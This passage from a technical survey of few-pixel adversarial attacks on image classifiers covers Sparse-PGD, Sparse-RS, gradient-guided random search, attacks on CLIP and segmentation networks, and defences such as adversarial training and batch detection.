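Their own attack, Sparse-PGD, avoids the problem by handling a pixel's colour change separately from the choice of which pixels to alter. It stores a proposed colour change and a selection score for every pixel, even if the pixel isn't currently selected. The k pixels with the highest scores form the mask, and only the changes under the mask are applied to the image.

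1. Run the network on the altered image and compute the gradient.
2. Move the proposed colours by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Adjust the selection scores, raising a pixel's score if its proposed colour would help the attack.
4. Select the k pixels with the highest scores again.

Step 3 needs a workaround because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change which pixels are selected, so the output stays the same. The attack calculates the slope as if each score smoothly controlled how much of that pixel's colour change is applied, but when it builds the image, it applies each change fully or not at all.

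Step 2 has two versions. The projected gradient changes only the colours of pixels in the mask, so it improves the current set. The unprojected gradient changes the colours of all pixels, which prepares those outside the mask for later use. In the trap above, the unprojected gradient would move b's proposed colour all the way to white while a was still selected. The slope of b's score would then be proportional to 3, compared with 2 for a, so b could overtake a and flip the label. Zhong and Liu found that neither version was best on every network, so a thorough test includes both.

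The mask can still get stuck, so if it stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new selection scores at random. A more basic weakness is that Sparse-PGD keeps every step, even one that raises the margin, so it relies on the gradient to predict the effect of large changes accurately.

Zhong and Liu built the test suite Sparse-AutoAttack partly because of that weakness. It runs Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, then with the projected gradient, and then Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients. Each attack gets up to 10,000 steps per image, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail.

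### Searching with output scores alone

CornerSearch first tests every pixel in the eight extreme colours and ranks the results by how much they help the attack. It then tries combinations drawn mainly from the top of the list. The first stage resembles one-pixel occlusion with eight replacement colours instead of one, so it can find a black pixel that matters only when it turns white. Like occlusion, it misses pixels that have an effect only when changed together. Croce and colleagues note that the first stage needs eight queries per pixel, which for an ImageNet photograph is more than 40 times the 10,000 queries they allowed other attacks.

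Sparse-RS uses random search rather than ranking pixels. It starts by giving k random pixels random extreme colours. At each step it restores some of them, changes the same number of other random pixels, and keeps the new set only if the margin has fallen. It replaces many pixels per step at first and only a few later. Every candidate uses the full budget of k pixels, since changing more pixels should make the attack more likely to succeed.

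With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS made a VGG network misclassify every ImageNet photograph in the test that it had originally classified correctly. The attack needed 171 queries on average, but the median was only 25. Half of the photographs were therefore misclassified after no more than 25 nearly random attempts. This would be very unlikely if only a few sets of 150 pixels could change the classification, so the set that the attack finds is probably one of a great many.

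Random choice becomes inefficient when few of the remaining pixels could help. If only ten of the 50,126 unchanged pixels in a photograph would lower the margin, a random pick finds one of them about once in 5,000 tries, and the new colour must also be right. The 2026 attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* still accepts only improvements but uses gradients to choose which swaps to try.

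Evolutionary methods also work from output scores. The one-pixel attack evolves candidates towards a single goal. A multi-objective search pursues several, such as a low margin, few changed pixels and small colour changes, and keeps every candidate that no other beats on all counts. For example, it would keep one image with five changed pixels and a margin of −0.2, and another with three changed pixels and a margin of 0.1, but drop a third with six changed pixels and a margin of 0.3. This avoids deciding in advance how many extra pixels a lower margin is worth.

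The disadvantage is that much of the effort goes into candidates that will never flip the label. *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports that SA-MOO, a multi-objective attack, took 9 to 23 minutes per ImageNet photograph, depending on the network, while Sparse-RS took between one and two minutes. SA-MOO changed more colour values too, an average of 1,392 against 758, though it also aims to keep each change small.

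### Changing pixels in groups

Group-sparse attacks limit the number of groups of pixels that change, where a group may be a row, a column, a square patch or some other shape. They are designed for changes such as a sticker on a road sign or a broken row on a screen, which scattered pixels model poorly.

Zhong and Liu extended Sparse-PGD by giving selection scores to positions instead of pixels. At each selected position, the attack stamps a fixed shape, such as a 3 × 3 square or a star, and the pixels under the stamps form the mask. The attack updates the colours as before. Stamps can overlap, so the number of positions may exceed the smallest number of shapes needed to cover the same pixels. In a test with fewer than five 3 × 3 patches, the two numbers differed by less than 5% on average.

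The ATOS attack of Heshmati and colleagues needs the weights, like Sparse-PGD, but takes no fixed budget. It covers the image with overlapping windows and minimises a smooth count of the windows that contain a change:

count ≈ Σ over windows of [ 1 − exp(−(sum of squared changes in the window) / 2σ²) ]

When σ is small, the first change in a window adds almost a full unit to the penalty, and further changes in the same window add almost nothing. Minimizing the penalty therefore favors gathering changes into a few compact areas. Earlier group attacks, starting with StrAttack and its sliding mask, were also designed to produce compact changes, but Heshmati and colleagues report that they either failed too often or didn't always do so.

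Group attacks are less suitable for finding the fewest pixels, because a 3 × 3 patch uses nine pixels even if only one of them affects the label.

### Can an attack serve as an explanation?

If changing a few pixels flips the label, those pixels seem to help explain why the network gave it. Cinà and colleagues suggest that attacks that change few input values can identify the features to which a network is most sensitive. Lin and colleagues go further and argue that people can interpret an attack if it is sparse enough.

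Lin and colleagues' attack starts with small changes across the whole image and learns which to remove, while those that remain can grow. On ImageNet, it needed to change 57 colour values on average. The researchers sort the changes into "obscuring noise", which covers features of the true class, and "leading noise", which adds features of the wrong class. In their main example, a VGG-16 network changes its label for a photograph from "candle" to "toilet tissue". Some altered pixels lie on the wick, and others within a shape that Lin and colleagues see as a roll of tissue.

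A successful attack proves by experiment that its pixel changes are enough to flip the network's label, which attribution scores don't prove. But the attacks described here don't show that their sets are contrastive explanations, because that would require ruling out that any smaller set could flip the label, whatever colours its pixels were given.

The evidence for the two kinds of noise is much weaker. It consists of heat maps for two photographs, the candle and a canoe that a ResNet-50 labelled "wing". Some of the maps come from Grad-CAM, which is too coarse to single out a few pixels. The others come from a sharper variant that relies on guided backpropagation, which did badly in the original randomisation test. Lin and colleagues don't report a direct test, though it would have been easy to restore one group of changed pixels at a time. If there are two kinds of noise, restoring only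 the pixels on the wick should bring back much of the "candle" logit, and restoring only the others should lower the "toilet tissue" logit.

The attack can also miss pixels that matter for explanation. To keep colours within range, it limits each change to the distance from the original value to the nearer end of the scale, so a value already at zero or full brightness can't change at all. Pixel b in the three-pixel example is black and decides the label, but it would never appear in an explanation based on this attack.

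The results for Sparse-RS also suggest that many different sets of pixels can flip the same label, and a reader could interpret each set differently in terms of wicks and tissue. As with sufficient sets, no single set can be the whole explanation.

Heshmati and colleagues make a narrower claim, offering group attacks as explanations mainly for networks trained to resist attacks. They accept that changes which fool ordinary networks often look like noise. In networks trained to resist attacks, they argue, a successful change has to replace a key region with recognisable features of the target class. This is more plausible, because such networks depend less on patterns that people can't see. But the changes are compact partly because of the window count, which favours compact changes for any network. Running the attack on the same images with windows of different sizes would show which regions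 persist.

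## How far can gradients be trusted, and how well do the strongest attacks work?

Attacks that choose pixels by gradient use the slope at the current image to predict the effect of fully changing a pixel's colour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a paper from November 2026, tests that prediction on 17 networks. The prediction is poor for choosing new pixels to change, but often much better for choosing which changes to undo. The researchers used these measurements to design an attack called gradient-guided random search (GRS), which matches or beats the strongest combination of earlier attacks on most networks.

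### Proposals and an acceptance rule

An attack allowed to change k pixels always has a current attempt, which consists of k pixels and a new colour for each. It repeatedly proposes a different attempt and applies a rule to decide whether to move to it. Every few-pixel attack can be described this way, whether or not it uses gradients.

Sparse-PGD accepts every gradient-based proposal, while Sparse-RS makes random proposals and accepts only improvements. Which attack is stronger depends on the network. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist few-pixel attacks, Sparse-PGD leaves a robust accuracy of 75% to 84%, while Sparse-RS leaves only 35% to 61%. On XCiT, a variant of the vision transformer, the better version of Sparse-PGD leaves a robust accuracy of 30.5% on ImageNet with 50 pixels, while Sparse-RS leaves 40.3%.

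A simple model shows why the acceptance rule matters. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, and the label flips once the attack has changed any ten of the helpful ones. The attack can change 20 pixels at a time, and the gradient contains no information about which pixels help. If the attack accepts every proposal, it succeeds only when its 20 pixels happen to include ten helpful ones, which takes around 70 million steps. If it swaps one pixel at a time and accepts only improvements, it keeps each helpful pixel it finds. Finding the first takes about 20 steps, finding the tenth takes about 45 more after the ninth, and finding all ten takes about 300 in total.

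The model assumes that the effects of separate pixels add up. In tests on real networks, the effect of adding one pixel plus the effect of removing another had a correlation of 0.95 to 1 with the effect of the swap. This supports the model for single swaps, but not necessarily for changes to ten pixels at once.

### Why a full pixel change can defeat the gradient

Suppose one grey pixel is black, and the margin depends on its brightness v as

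m = 0.5 − 2v + 3v².

Turning the pixel white raises the margin from 0.5 to 1.5. The slope at v = 0 is −2, so the gradient wrongly predicts that the margin will fall to −1.5 and the label will flip. The gradient is accurate enough to be useful for a change of 0.1, where it predicts a fall of 0.2 and the true fall is 0.17.

The paper gives a general limit on this error. If a pixel has C colour channels, then

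|true change in margin − predicted change| ≤ λC/2

where λ is the local curvature, the fastest rate at which the slopes for that pixel can change as its colour changes. To derive the limit, move the pixel in a straight line from its old colour to its new one. A fraction t of the way along, the slopes can differ from their starting values by at most λt times the length of the move. Multiplying by the length again and averaging over t gives λ/2 times the squared length. Each channel can move by at most 1, so the squared length is at most C. In the example λ is 6 and C is 1, so the limit is 3, and the actual error is exactly 3.

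Gradients work better for attacks that change every pixel slightly because the limit on the prediction's error grows with the square of the change's length. If each channel can move by only 8 levels out of 255, the predicted effect of a pixel is about 32 times smaller than for a full change, but the limit on the error is about 1,000 times smaller.

For a full change to a pixel, the gradient guarantees a lower margin only if the predicted fall is larger than λC/2. It guarantees which of two pixels lowers the margin more only if their predicted falls differ by more than the sum of their error limits. A ranking of pixels can therefore be wrong even when every slope is correct.

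The researchers measured the errors directly rather than estimating λ. The formula applies only loosely to ReLU networks, whose slopes jump when a unit switches on or off.

### Measuring the predictions

For each network, the researchers ran a search and paused it just before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, they took 64 images whose labels the search had not yet flipped. They changed each unaltered pixel in turn, restored each altered pixel in turn, and compared the true effects with two scores calculated from the gradient.

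The add score is the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts from changing one more pixel:

add score_i = Σ over channels c of max(−g_ic(1 − x_ic), g_ic x_ic)

Here g_ic is the slope of the margin and x_ic is the current value. The score accounts for the direction of the slope and how far the pixel can move, both of which a plain saliency map leaves out. In the three-pixel example, where s = 2a − 3b + 0.5c − 0.1 and the image is (1, 0, 1), the add scores are 2, 3 and 0.5. The critical pixel b ranks first, and the scores are exact because that classifier is linear.

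The drop score applies to a pixel that the attack has already changed by an amount v:

drop score_j = −Σ over channels c of g_jc v_jc

This product predicts how much the margin would rise if the attack restored the pixel's original colour. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the same product, with the opposite sign, to decide which pixels to freeze.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the true effect, just before step 1,000. A value of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means there is no relation, and a negative value means the order tends to be reversed. The last column shows how often the gradient's signs gave the best of the eight extreme colours. A random choice would do so 12.5% of the time. "Robust" networks were trained on images with small changes spread over all their pixels.

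| Networks | Dataset | Add score | Drop score | Best colour picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| Nine robust networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26–36% |
| Two trained against few-pixel attacks | CIFAR-10 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 13% and 11% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
| Four robust networks | ImageNet | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15–23% |

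On ImageNet, the add score is nearly useless for ordering pixels on the robust networks and slightly worse than random order on the standard one. The drop score is much better on all five networks. The error limit doesn't explain this difference, because restoring a pixel is as large a step as changing it.

The top of the ranking can be misleading. On two of the robust ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that changing one of the 0.1% of unchanged pixels with the highest add scores (about 50 pixels per image) would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. Changing one actually raised the margin by an average of 0.02 on one network and 0.05 on the other. On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, changing a top pixel did lower the margin, but by only a fifth or a sixth of the predicted amount.

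The researchers conclude that the pixels with the largest gradients also have the least linear effects. Robust networks may be especially prone to this because their gradients concentrate on a few pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this concentration to training on attacked images, which acts like a penalty on the sum of the gradients' absolute values and pushes many gradients towards zero. The resulting saliency maps are easier for people to read, but recolouring their brightest pixels won't necessarily change the label.

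### What this means for importance rankings

These results seem to conflict with DeepCheck's, where a gradient-based ranking quickly led to a critical pixel in every image. But DeepCheck used a tiny network. It also looked only for attacks that leave every unit's on/off state unchanged, so the gradient was exact for every attack it could find.

Gradient guidance also helps more early in the search. On the three robust convolutional networks for ImageNet, gradient-guided proposals lowered the margin 1.2 to 2.2 times as often as Sparse-RS proposals before step 100, but only 0.5 to 0.8 times as often before step 1,000. By step 1,000, the search has already used many of the best pixels, and only the hard images remain. The low correlations in the table therefore don't show that a ranking of the original photograph's pixels is useless.

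An importance ranking is best used in the search for an attack as a list of candidate pixels to test on the network. Testing only the top few is risky because the gradient may be most wrong for those pixels. Once an attack has changed some pixels, a ranking of their contributions is more trustworthy and can help undo the changes that aren't needed.

### Five rules for an attack

GRS starts with k random pixels in random colours, and at each step swaps some of them for others. The measurements led to five rules:

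1. Accept a swap only if it lowers the true margin.
2. Follow the ranking of pixels to add loosely, so that lower-ranked pixels also get a chance.
3. Follow the ranking of pixels to restore more closely.
4. Set each channel of a new pixel to zero or full brightness according to the sign of its gradient, and don't adjust the colour afterwards.
5. Don't propose the same pixel twice until a swap has succeeded.

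GRS follows a ranking loosely by drawing pixels at random with probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's score exceeds the average and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 4, a pixel with z = 1 is 1.3 times as likely to be drawn as an average pixel, and one with z = 10 is 12 times as likely. At T = 1, these ratios are 2.7 and about 22,000.

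On the robust convolutional networks for ImageNet, a few scores for adding pixels are so extreme that even at T = 2 the attack would choose among only one to three of 50,126 pixels. GRS uses T = 4 for adding pixels. Lowering it to 1 weakened the attack, raising the robust accuracy of two ImageNet networks from 7.4% to 13.0% and from 7.8% to 11.0%.

A high temperature also limits the damage from a bad ranking. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the helpful pixels score one standard deviation below average, so the ranking favors unhelpful pixels. By a bound in the paper, proposals at T = 4 still succeed at least 75% as often as random ones. At T = 1, the bound falls to 22%.

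When restoring pixels, GRS uses T = 1 because the drop score is more reliable and there are only k pixels to choose from. On the four robust ImageNet networks, restoring a pixel chosen with T = 1 lost 35% to 37% less of the attack's progress than restoring a random one. With T = 4, the reduction was only 13% to 14%.

The gradient, and therefore both rankings, stays the same until the attack accepts a swap, so without the fifth rule GRS would keep drawing the same few high-scoring pixels that had just failed. GRS clears the list of excluded pixels after each success, or when too few other pixels are left.

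### Which rules matter most

The researchers removed the rules one at a time to test them. Accepting every proposal weakened the attack by far the most, raising robust accuracy by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points in five CIFAR-10 tests and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on the five ImageNet networks with 50 pixels.

The gradient contributed less. In an earlier version of GRS, replacing the signs with random extreme colours lowered its performance by 0.9 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, and drawing pixels uniformly instead of by rank lowered it by 0.5 to 1.3. Removing the gradient altogether lowered it by 1.3 to 5.9 points. Allowing repeated proposals lowered it by 1.1 to 2.0 points on the robust convolutional ImageNet networks and by 4.0 on one of the networks trained against few-pixel attacks, but by almost nothing elsewhere.

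So most of the attack's strength comes from running the network to check each change. The gradient helps choose which changes to check, and it is at least as useful for choosing colours as for choosing locations.

On the two networks trained against few-pixel attacks, both scores point the wrong way and the gradient's choice of colour is no better than chance. Yet GRS matches Sparse-RS on one of them and beats it by 3.4 points on the other, and removing the gradient's guidance there makes GRS weaker. The gradient evidently helps over a whole run in a way that measurements of single steps don't capture, and this remains unexplained.

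### The comparison with sparse-AutoAttack

The usual standard for testing few-pixel robustness is sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), Zhong and Liu's combination of two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS. To save time, each attack runs only on the images where the earlier attacks failed.

Gradient masking makes a network's gradients misleading even though successful attacks still exist, so testing with gradient attacks alone would make the network look safer than it is. Including Sparse-RS in the test guards against this because it doesn't use gradients. Zhong and Liu found masking to be common with few-pixel attacks.

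The drawback is that running all three attacks takes more computation than running GRS. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, 10,000 steps of all three attacks take the equivalent of 70,000 forward passes per image, compared with 30,000 for GRS. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while running the three attacks in full took 527 to 699 seconds.

The table shows robust accuracy after 10,000 steps, as a percentage of all test images. Lower figures mean a stronger attack. Images that the network misclassified before the attack count as not robust. The L∞ and L2 networks were trained against changes limited by the L∞ norm and the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes), respectively.

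| Network | Dataset | Pixels changed | Best single attack in sAA | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Standard ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Robust ResNet-18 (L∞) | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Robust ResNet-18 (L2) | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Robust XCiT (L∞) | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
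| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 50 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (L∞) | ImageNet | 50 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Robust XCiT (L∞) | ImageNet | 20 | 48.0 | 46.1 | 44.6 |
| Robust XCiT (L∞) | ImageNet | 50 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Robust XCiT (L∞) | ImageNet | 100 | 15.8 | 14.7 | 14.5 |

One-pixel attacks fail on most images, but accuracy falls quickly as the attacker changes more pixels. On CIFAR-10, changing five pixels (0.5% of the image) leaves only about 6% of the test images correctly classified, and changing ten leaves almost none. On ImageNet, changing 50 pixels (0.1% of the image) leaves the standard network correct on about 3% of images.

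GRS was significantly stronger than sAA in eight of the 18 main comparisons, level with it in nine and weaker in one, on the CIFAR-10 network with L2 training. sAA was also stronger on the standard ResNet-50 with 100 pixels, where it flipped every image that GRS flipped and six more. With 50 pixels on the same network, sAA was significantly stronger than one of three GRS runs with different random starts.

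Neither method finds every attack. Over all the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS flipped 455 images that sAA missed, and sAA flipped 263 that GRS missed. Counting an image as robust only if neither method flipped it lowers robust accuracy to 23.4% for XCiT with 50 pixels and to 15.0% for the standard ResNet-50 with 20 pixels. The robust accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits that a better attack could lower.

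Luck also matters within a single method. Two 10,000-step runs of the earlier version of GRS together flipped more images than one 23,000-step run in 9 of 13 CIFAR-10 tests. This suggests that a search can get stuck and that restarting it is often better than continuing.

Evidence on transformers is limited, but XCiT withstood GRS better than the three robust convolutional networks on ImageNet. With 50 pixels, its robust accuracy was 26.4%, compared with 4.0% to 7.7% for the convolutional networks. With 100 pixels, XCiT's accuracy fell to 14.5%. On CIFAR-10, XCiT also did better than the convolutional networks with L∞ training, but by a smaller margin. The networks differ in training method as well as design, so the advantage may not come from the transformer design.

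### When the colours are limited too

To make the altered pixels harder to see, Zhong and Liu also tested patterns with a limit on how much each colour value could change. They used a standard ResNet-34 with 83% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A circle of 208 pixels reduced accuracy to 8.8% when each value could change by up to 64 levels out of 255, but only to 44.2% when the limit was 8 levels. More pixels can make up for smaller changes, since a letter A of 1,747 pixels reduced accuracy to 2.0% even with the limit of 8.

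*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) attacks vision-language models, which handle both images and text, under a similar restriction. It changes only the 1,532 pixels on a thin X across a 384 × 384 image, about 1% of the total, and each colour value can change by at most a quarter of its range.

The first tests used four CLIP networks, which turn images and phrases into lists of numbers and label an image with the phrase whose list is most similar. On 300 photographs in 80 categories, the X reduced one network's accuracy from 97% to 30%, and the most resistant network's from 98% to about 64%.

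The attack chooses colours but not locations, so it can be used to test how much location matters. Hu and colleagues compared the X with the pixels that had the largest gradients in the original photograph, using the same number of pixels and the same colour limit. The gradient-ranked pixels produced a chosen wrong label for 94.4% of images, and the X did so for 83.4%. The ranking was clearly better, but with this many pixels even a fixed pattern usually worked. Gradients may have been more reliable here than in the GRS measurements, because the bound on their error is one sixteenth as large for a change of a quarter of the range as for a full change.

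Hu and colleagues then gave the altered photographs to six models that write captions and answer questions. They used GPT-4 to score the captions out of 100, and the scores were 16 to 59 points lower than for the original photographs. The share of correct answers fell by 15 to 44 percentage points. The caption scores are weak evidence, because they agreed only moderately with a second GPT model's scores and no people checked them.

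Altering a few pixels could disrupt these models' answers, but the attack was much worse at producing a particular wrong description. In a stricter test on 214 images, CLIP gave the altered photographs the chosen wrong label 83% of the time, but the captions never mentioned the chosen category.

### Detecting objects and labelling whole scenes

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels each one. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) attacks detectors by altering the pixels that a causal analysis identifies as responsible for a detection. The simplest versions use only the detector's labels. Under the same limits on how visibly the image could change, they succeeded at least 2.3 times as often as attacks not guided by the causal analysis. The pixels that explain a detection can therefore be good targets for an attack, even when no gradient is available.

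Semantic segmentation gives every pixel its own label, such as "road" or "person", so an attacker must change thousands of labels instead of one. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) does this using only the predicted labels, with up to 1,000 queries per image. It trains a small network to choose pixels and colours separately within the region of each predicted class, so that the attack doesn't use all its queries on one large, easy region.

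The attack's reward is the number of newly wrong labels minus the number that have gone back to the original prediction. Counting every changed label would also reward the attack for undoing its own progress.

Song and colleagues measured the damage by mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. The score is the average over the classes, and a perfect prediction scores 1. The table shows results on 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset.

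| Network | Type | Pixels changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | convolutional | 3.5% | 0.793 | 0.057 |
| DeepLabV3 | convolutional | 3.3% | 0.798 | 0.101 |
| SegFormer | transformer | 4.0% | 0.802 | 0.341 |
| SETR | transformer | 3.9% | 0.780 | 0.481 |
| PSPNet trained on attacked images | convolutional | 4.2% | 0.714 | 0.405 |

These budgets are much larger than those in the classifier tests. 3.5% of a 224 × 224 image would be about 1,800 pixels. But the damage spreads far beyond the altered pixels. The labels for traffic signs, traffic lights and people were among those that deteriorated quickly, mostly within about 200 queries.

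## What protects a classifier against changes to a few pixels?

The attacks described so far require the attacker to set chosen pixels to exact values in the network's input. The attacker also needs the network's weights, or enough queries to find pixels that work. Some defences try to remove these conditions. Others train the network to tolerate the changes, or prove that no change within the budget can flip the label.

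### What the attacker needs

An attacker can set every pixel exactly by uploading an uncompressed file at the classifier's input size, but has much less control when they can only change the scene in front of a camera. The camera's lens and software spread each point of light over several pixels, and a slight movement shifts the whole pattern, which can make an attack fail. When Vargas and Su moved successful one-pixel attacks to a neighbouring pixel, about two thirds stopped working.

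Physical attacks exist, but they use larger marks. Zhong and Liu mention broken pixels on LED screens that fool object detectors, and stickers on road signs. Deng and colleagues discuss real-world attacks on driving systems as patch attacks, in which the altered pixels lie close together. A sticker can cover hundreds of pixels in the camera's image, so these cases don't show that anyone can change a classifier's label by controlling one or five isolated pixels through a camera.

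Limiting the number of queries helps against some attackers. The original one-pixel attack ran the network more than 12,000 times per CIFAR-10 image on average. But when allowed to change 150 pixels, Sparse-RS needed at most 25 queries for half of the ImageNet photographs it was tested on. An attacker who has the weights can also do the whole search offline.

### Resizing, filtering and compression

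Processing the image before classification can weaken an isolated change. Suppose the system halves the width and height of a grey image by averaging each 2 × 2 block. Turning one black pixel white then changes the averaged pixel by only a quarter of the range from black to white. An attacker has to change all four pixels in a black block to turn the averaged pixel white, so an attacker limited to changing 20 pixels can fully control only five averaged pixels.

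A median filter is more effective against single dots because it replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. One bright dot on a dark coat is only one value of nine, so it disappears. But if the attacker paints five of the nine white, the middle value is white too.

JPEG compression divides the image into 8 × 8 blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A single dot consists of many weak patterns, and rounding removes some of them. This makes the dot fainter and adds slight ripples to the pixels around it.

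Morshed and colleagues list such transformations among the defences against one-pixel attacks, along with methods that find and repair altered pixels. How well a transformation works depends on whether the attacker knows about it. If an experimenter attacks the network alone and then compresses the altered images, the test measures protection only against an attacker who is unaware of the compression. An attacker who can query the complete system can search for changes that survive it. An attacker who has the weights can calculate exact gradients through an averaging step. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can use a smooth approximation, much as Sparse-PGD does for its mask.

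Processing an image can also make the classifier less certain of the right answer. Su and colleagues found that one-pixel attacks succeeded more often on a dataset that included blurred and rotated pictures, and they attributed this partly to the networks' lower confidence. A filter that blurs every input might therefore shrink the right class's margin over the others as well as the attacker's changes, unless the network has trained on filtered images.

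### Detecting altered images

A detector tries to flag suspicious inputs without changing the classifier. Many detectors learn from examples of particular attacks, which limits their use against new ones. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean images.

Attacked images can be detected by comparing a batch of images with a reference set, using the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer for each image. One statistic measures whether these outputs are more or less spread out in the batch than in the reference set. Another measures how the outputs vary when random noise is added to the images, since attacked images tend to lie near a boundary between labels and have less stable outputs.

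To set the alarm threshold, the detector pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the statistics for each split. It might raise an alarm only if the real score exceeds 95% of the scores from the random splits. If the batch is clean, the real split is like any other random split, so the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

The detector caught essentially every batch of ten attacked images when each colour value could change by up to 4 levels out of 255. In a separate test, an earlier method that compares average outputs had caught 91% of attacked batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues also tested their detector on batches in which as few as 20% of the images were altered. It withstood an attack designed to evade it.

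These main results are for L∞ and L2 attacks, which can spread small changes over the whole image, so they don't establish a detection rate for few-pixel attacks. The noise statistic may also detect few-pixel attacks, because the search usually stops as soon as the label flips, which leaves the image close to a decision boundary. But these attacks make large changes to the pixels they alter, while the argument for the statistic is based on small changes.

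Testing batches also works better against attackers who send thousands of altered copies of one photograph, because the detector then has many altered images to test. An attacker who prepares the attack offline needs to submit only one altered image, which may arrive in a batch of clean ones. An alarm doesn't identify which image was altered, and Zhou and colleagues accept that harmless changes in the incoming pictures can trigger one.

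An attacker who knows the detector can make evading it part of the search, for example by rejecting any swap that raises the detector's score. A detection rate against existing attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector will catch future ones. Zhou and colleagues note that a detector based on diffusion models, which are image generators, was vulnerable to attacks designed around such models. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, give another example, defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities. Carlini and Wagner later found attacks that got past it.

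### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks the network while it is learning. The aim is to choose weights that minimise

average over training images of [ the largest loss that any k-pixel change can cause ]

where the loss measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the true label. Nobody can calculate the largest loss exactly for a real network, so Zhong and Liu approximate it with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD before every update of the weights. Their sAT method trains on the attacked images. The sTRADES variant trains on the clean images and adds a penalty when the network's output for an attacked copy differs from its output for the original.

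In the November 2026 tests of GRS, the gradient-guided random search, the attacker could change 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. The sAT network still classified 34.8% of all test images correctly, and the sTRADES network 58.0%. Nine networks trained against small changes to every pixel classified only 3.1% to 11.8% correctly.

The table gives robust accuracy as a percentage at each budget under an earlier version of GRS, from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. The L∞ and L2 columns each show one network trained against small changes to all pixels.

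| Pixels changed | Ordinary training | L∞ training | L2 training | sAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 71.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22.5 | 32.1 | 57.3 |
| 15 | not tested | 9.5 | 14.3 | 45.9 |
| 20 | not tested | 4.3 | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| 30 | not tested | 0.4 | 0.5 | 19.7 |

Training against small changes to all pixels therefore helps against an attacker who can change five pixels, even though it is designed for a different threat. Its benefit almost disappears at 20 pixels, while the benefit of sAT declines more slowly.

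These figures are upper limits on the true robustness. Combining GRS with sparse-AutoAttack lowers sAT's result with 20 pixels to 31.9% and sTRADES's to 56.3%. The choice of attack matters especially here because both networks learned to resist Sparse-PGD, so they look much more robust when tested with it alone.

Robustness reduces accuracy on clean images, and these tests put an upper limit on the loss, because clean accuracy can't be lower than accuracy under attack. A weakened GRS that accepted every swap left sTRADES correct on 87.2% of images, and Sparse-PGD with five pixels left sAT correct on 80.4%. An ordinary ResNet18 in Levine and Feizi's work reached 93.0%. By that comparison, sTRADES loses at most about 6 percentage points of clean accuracy and sAT at most about 13.

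### Why a cheaper version of the training fails

Training with 20 attack steps per update takes about 20 times as much computation. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried a single step instead. In their tests, robust accuracy against sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to zero for sAT, and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

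The next table shows what happened to sAT with one-step training. All the attacks in it change 20 pixels, but the training budget varies.

| Pixels changed in training | Accuracy on clean images | Under the one-step attack | Under sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 40 | 70.2% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| 120 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

The networks classified images altered by the one-step attack more accurately than clean ones. They had learned to handle that attack's changes, and perhaps even to infer the label from them, since the attack uses the true label to calculate its gradient.

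Zhong and colleagues then checked whether the one-step attack was choosing the wrong pixels or changing them by the wrong amount. They scaled its changes down to between 10% and 80% of their original size. For the network trained with 20 pixels, accuracy stayed at or above 69% at every scale, so the size of the changes didn't explain why the attack was weaker. The stronger attacks succeeded by changing different pixels.

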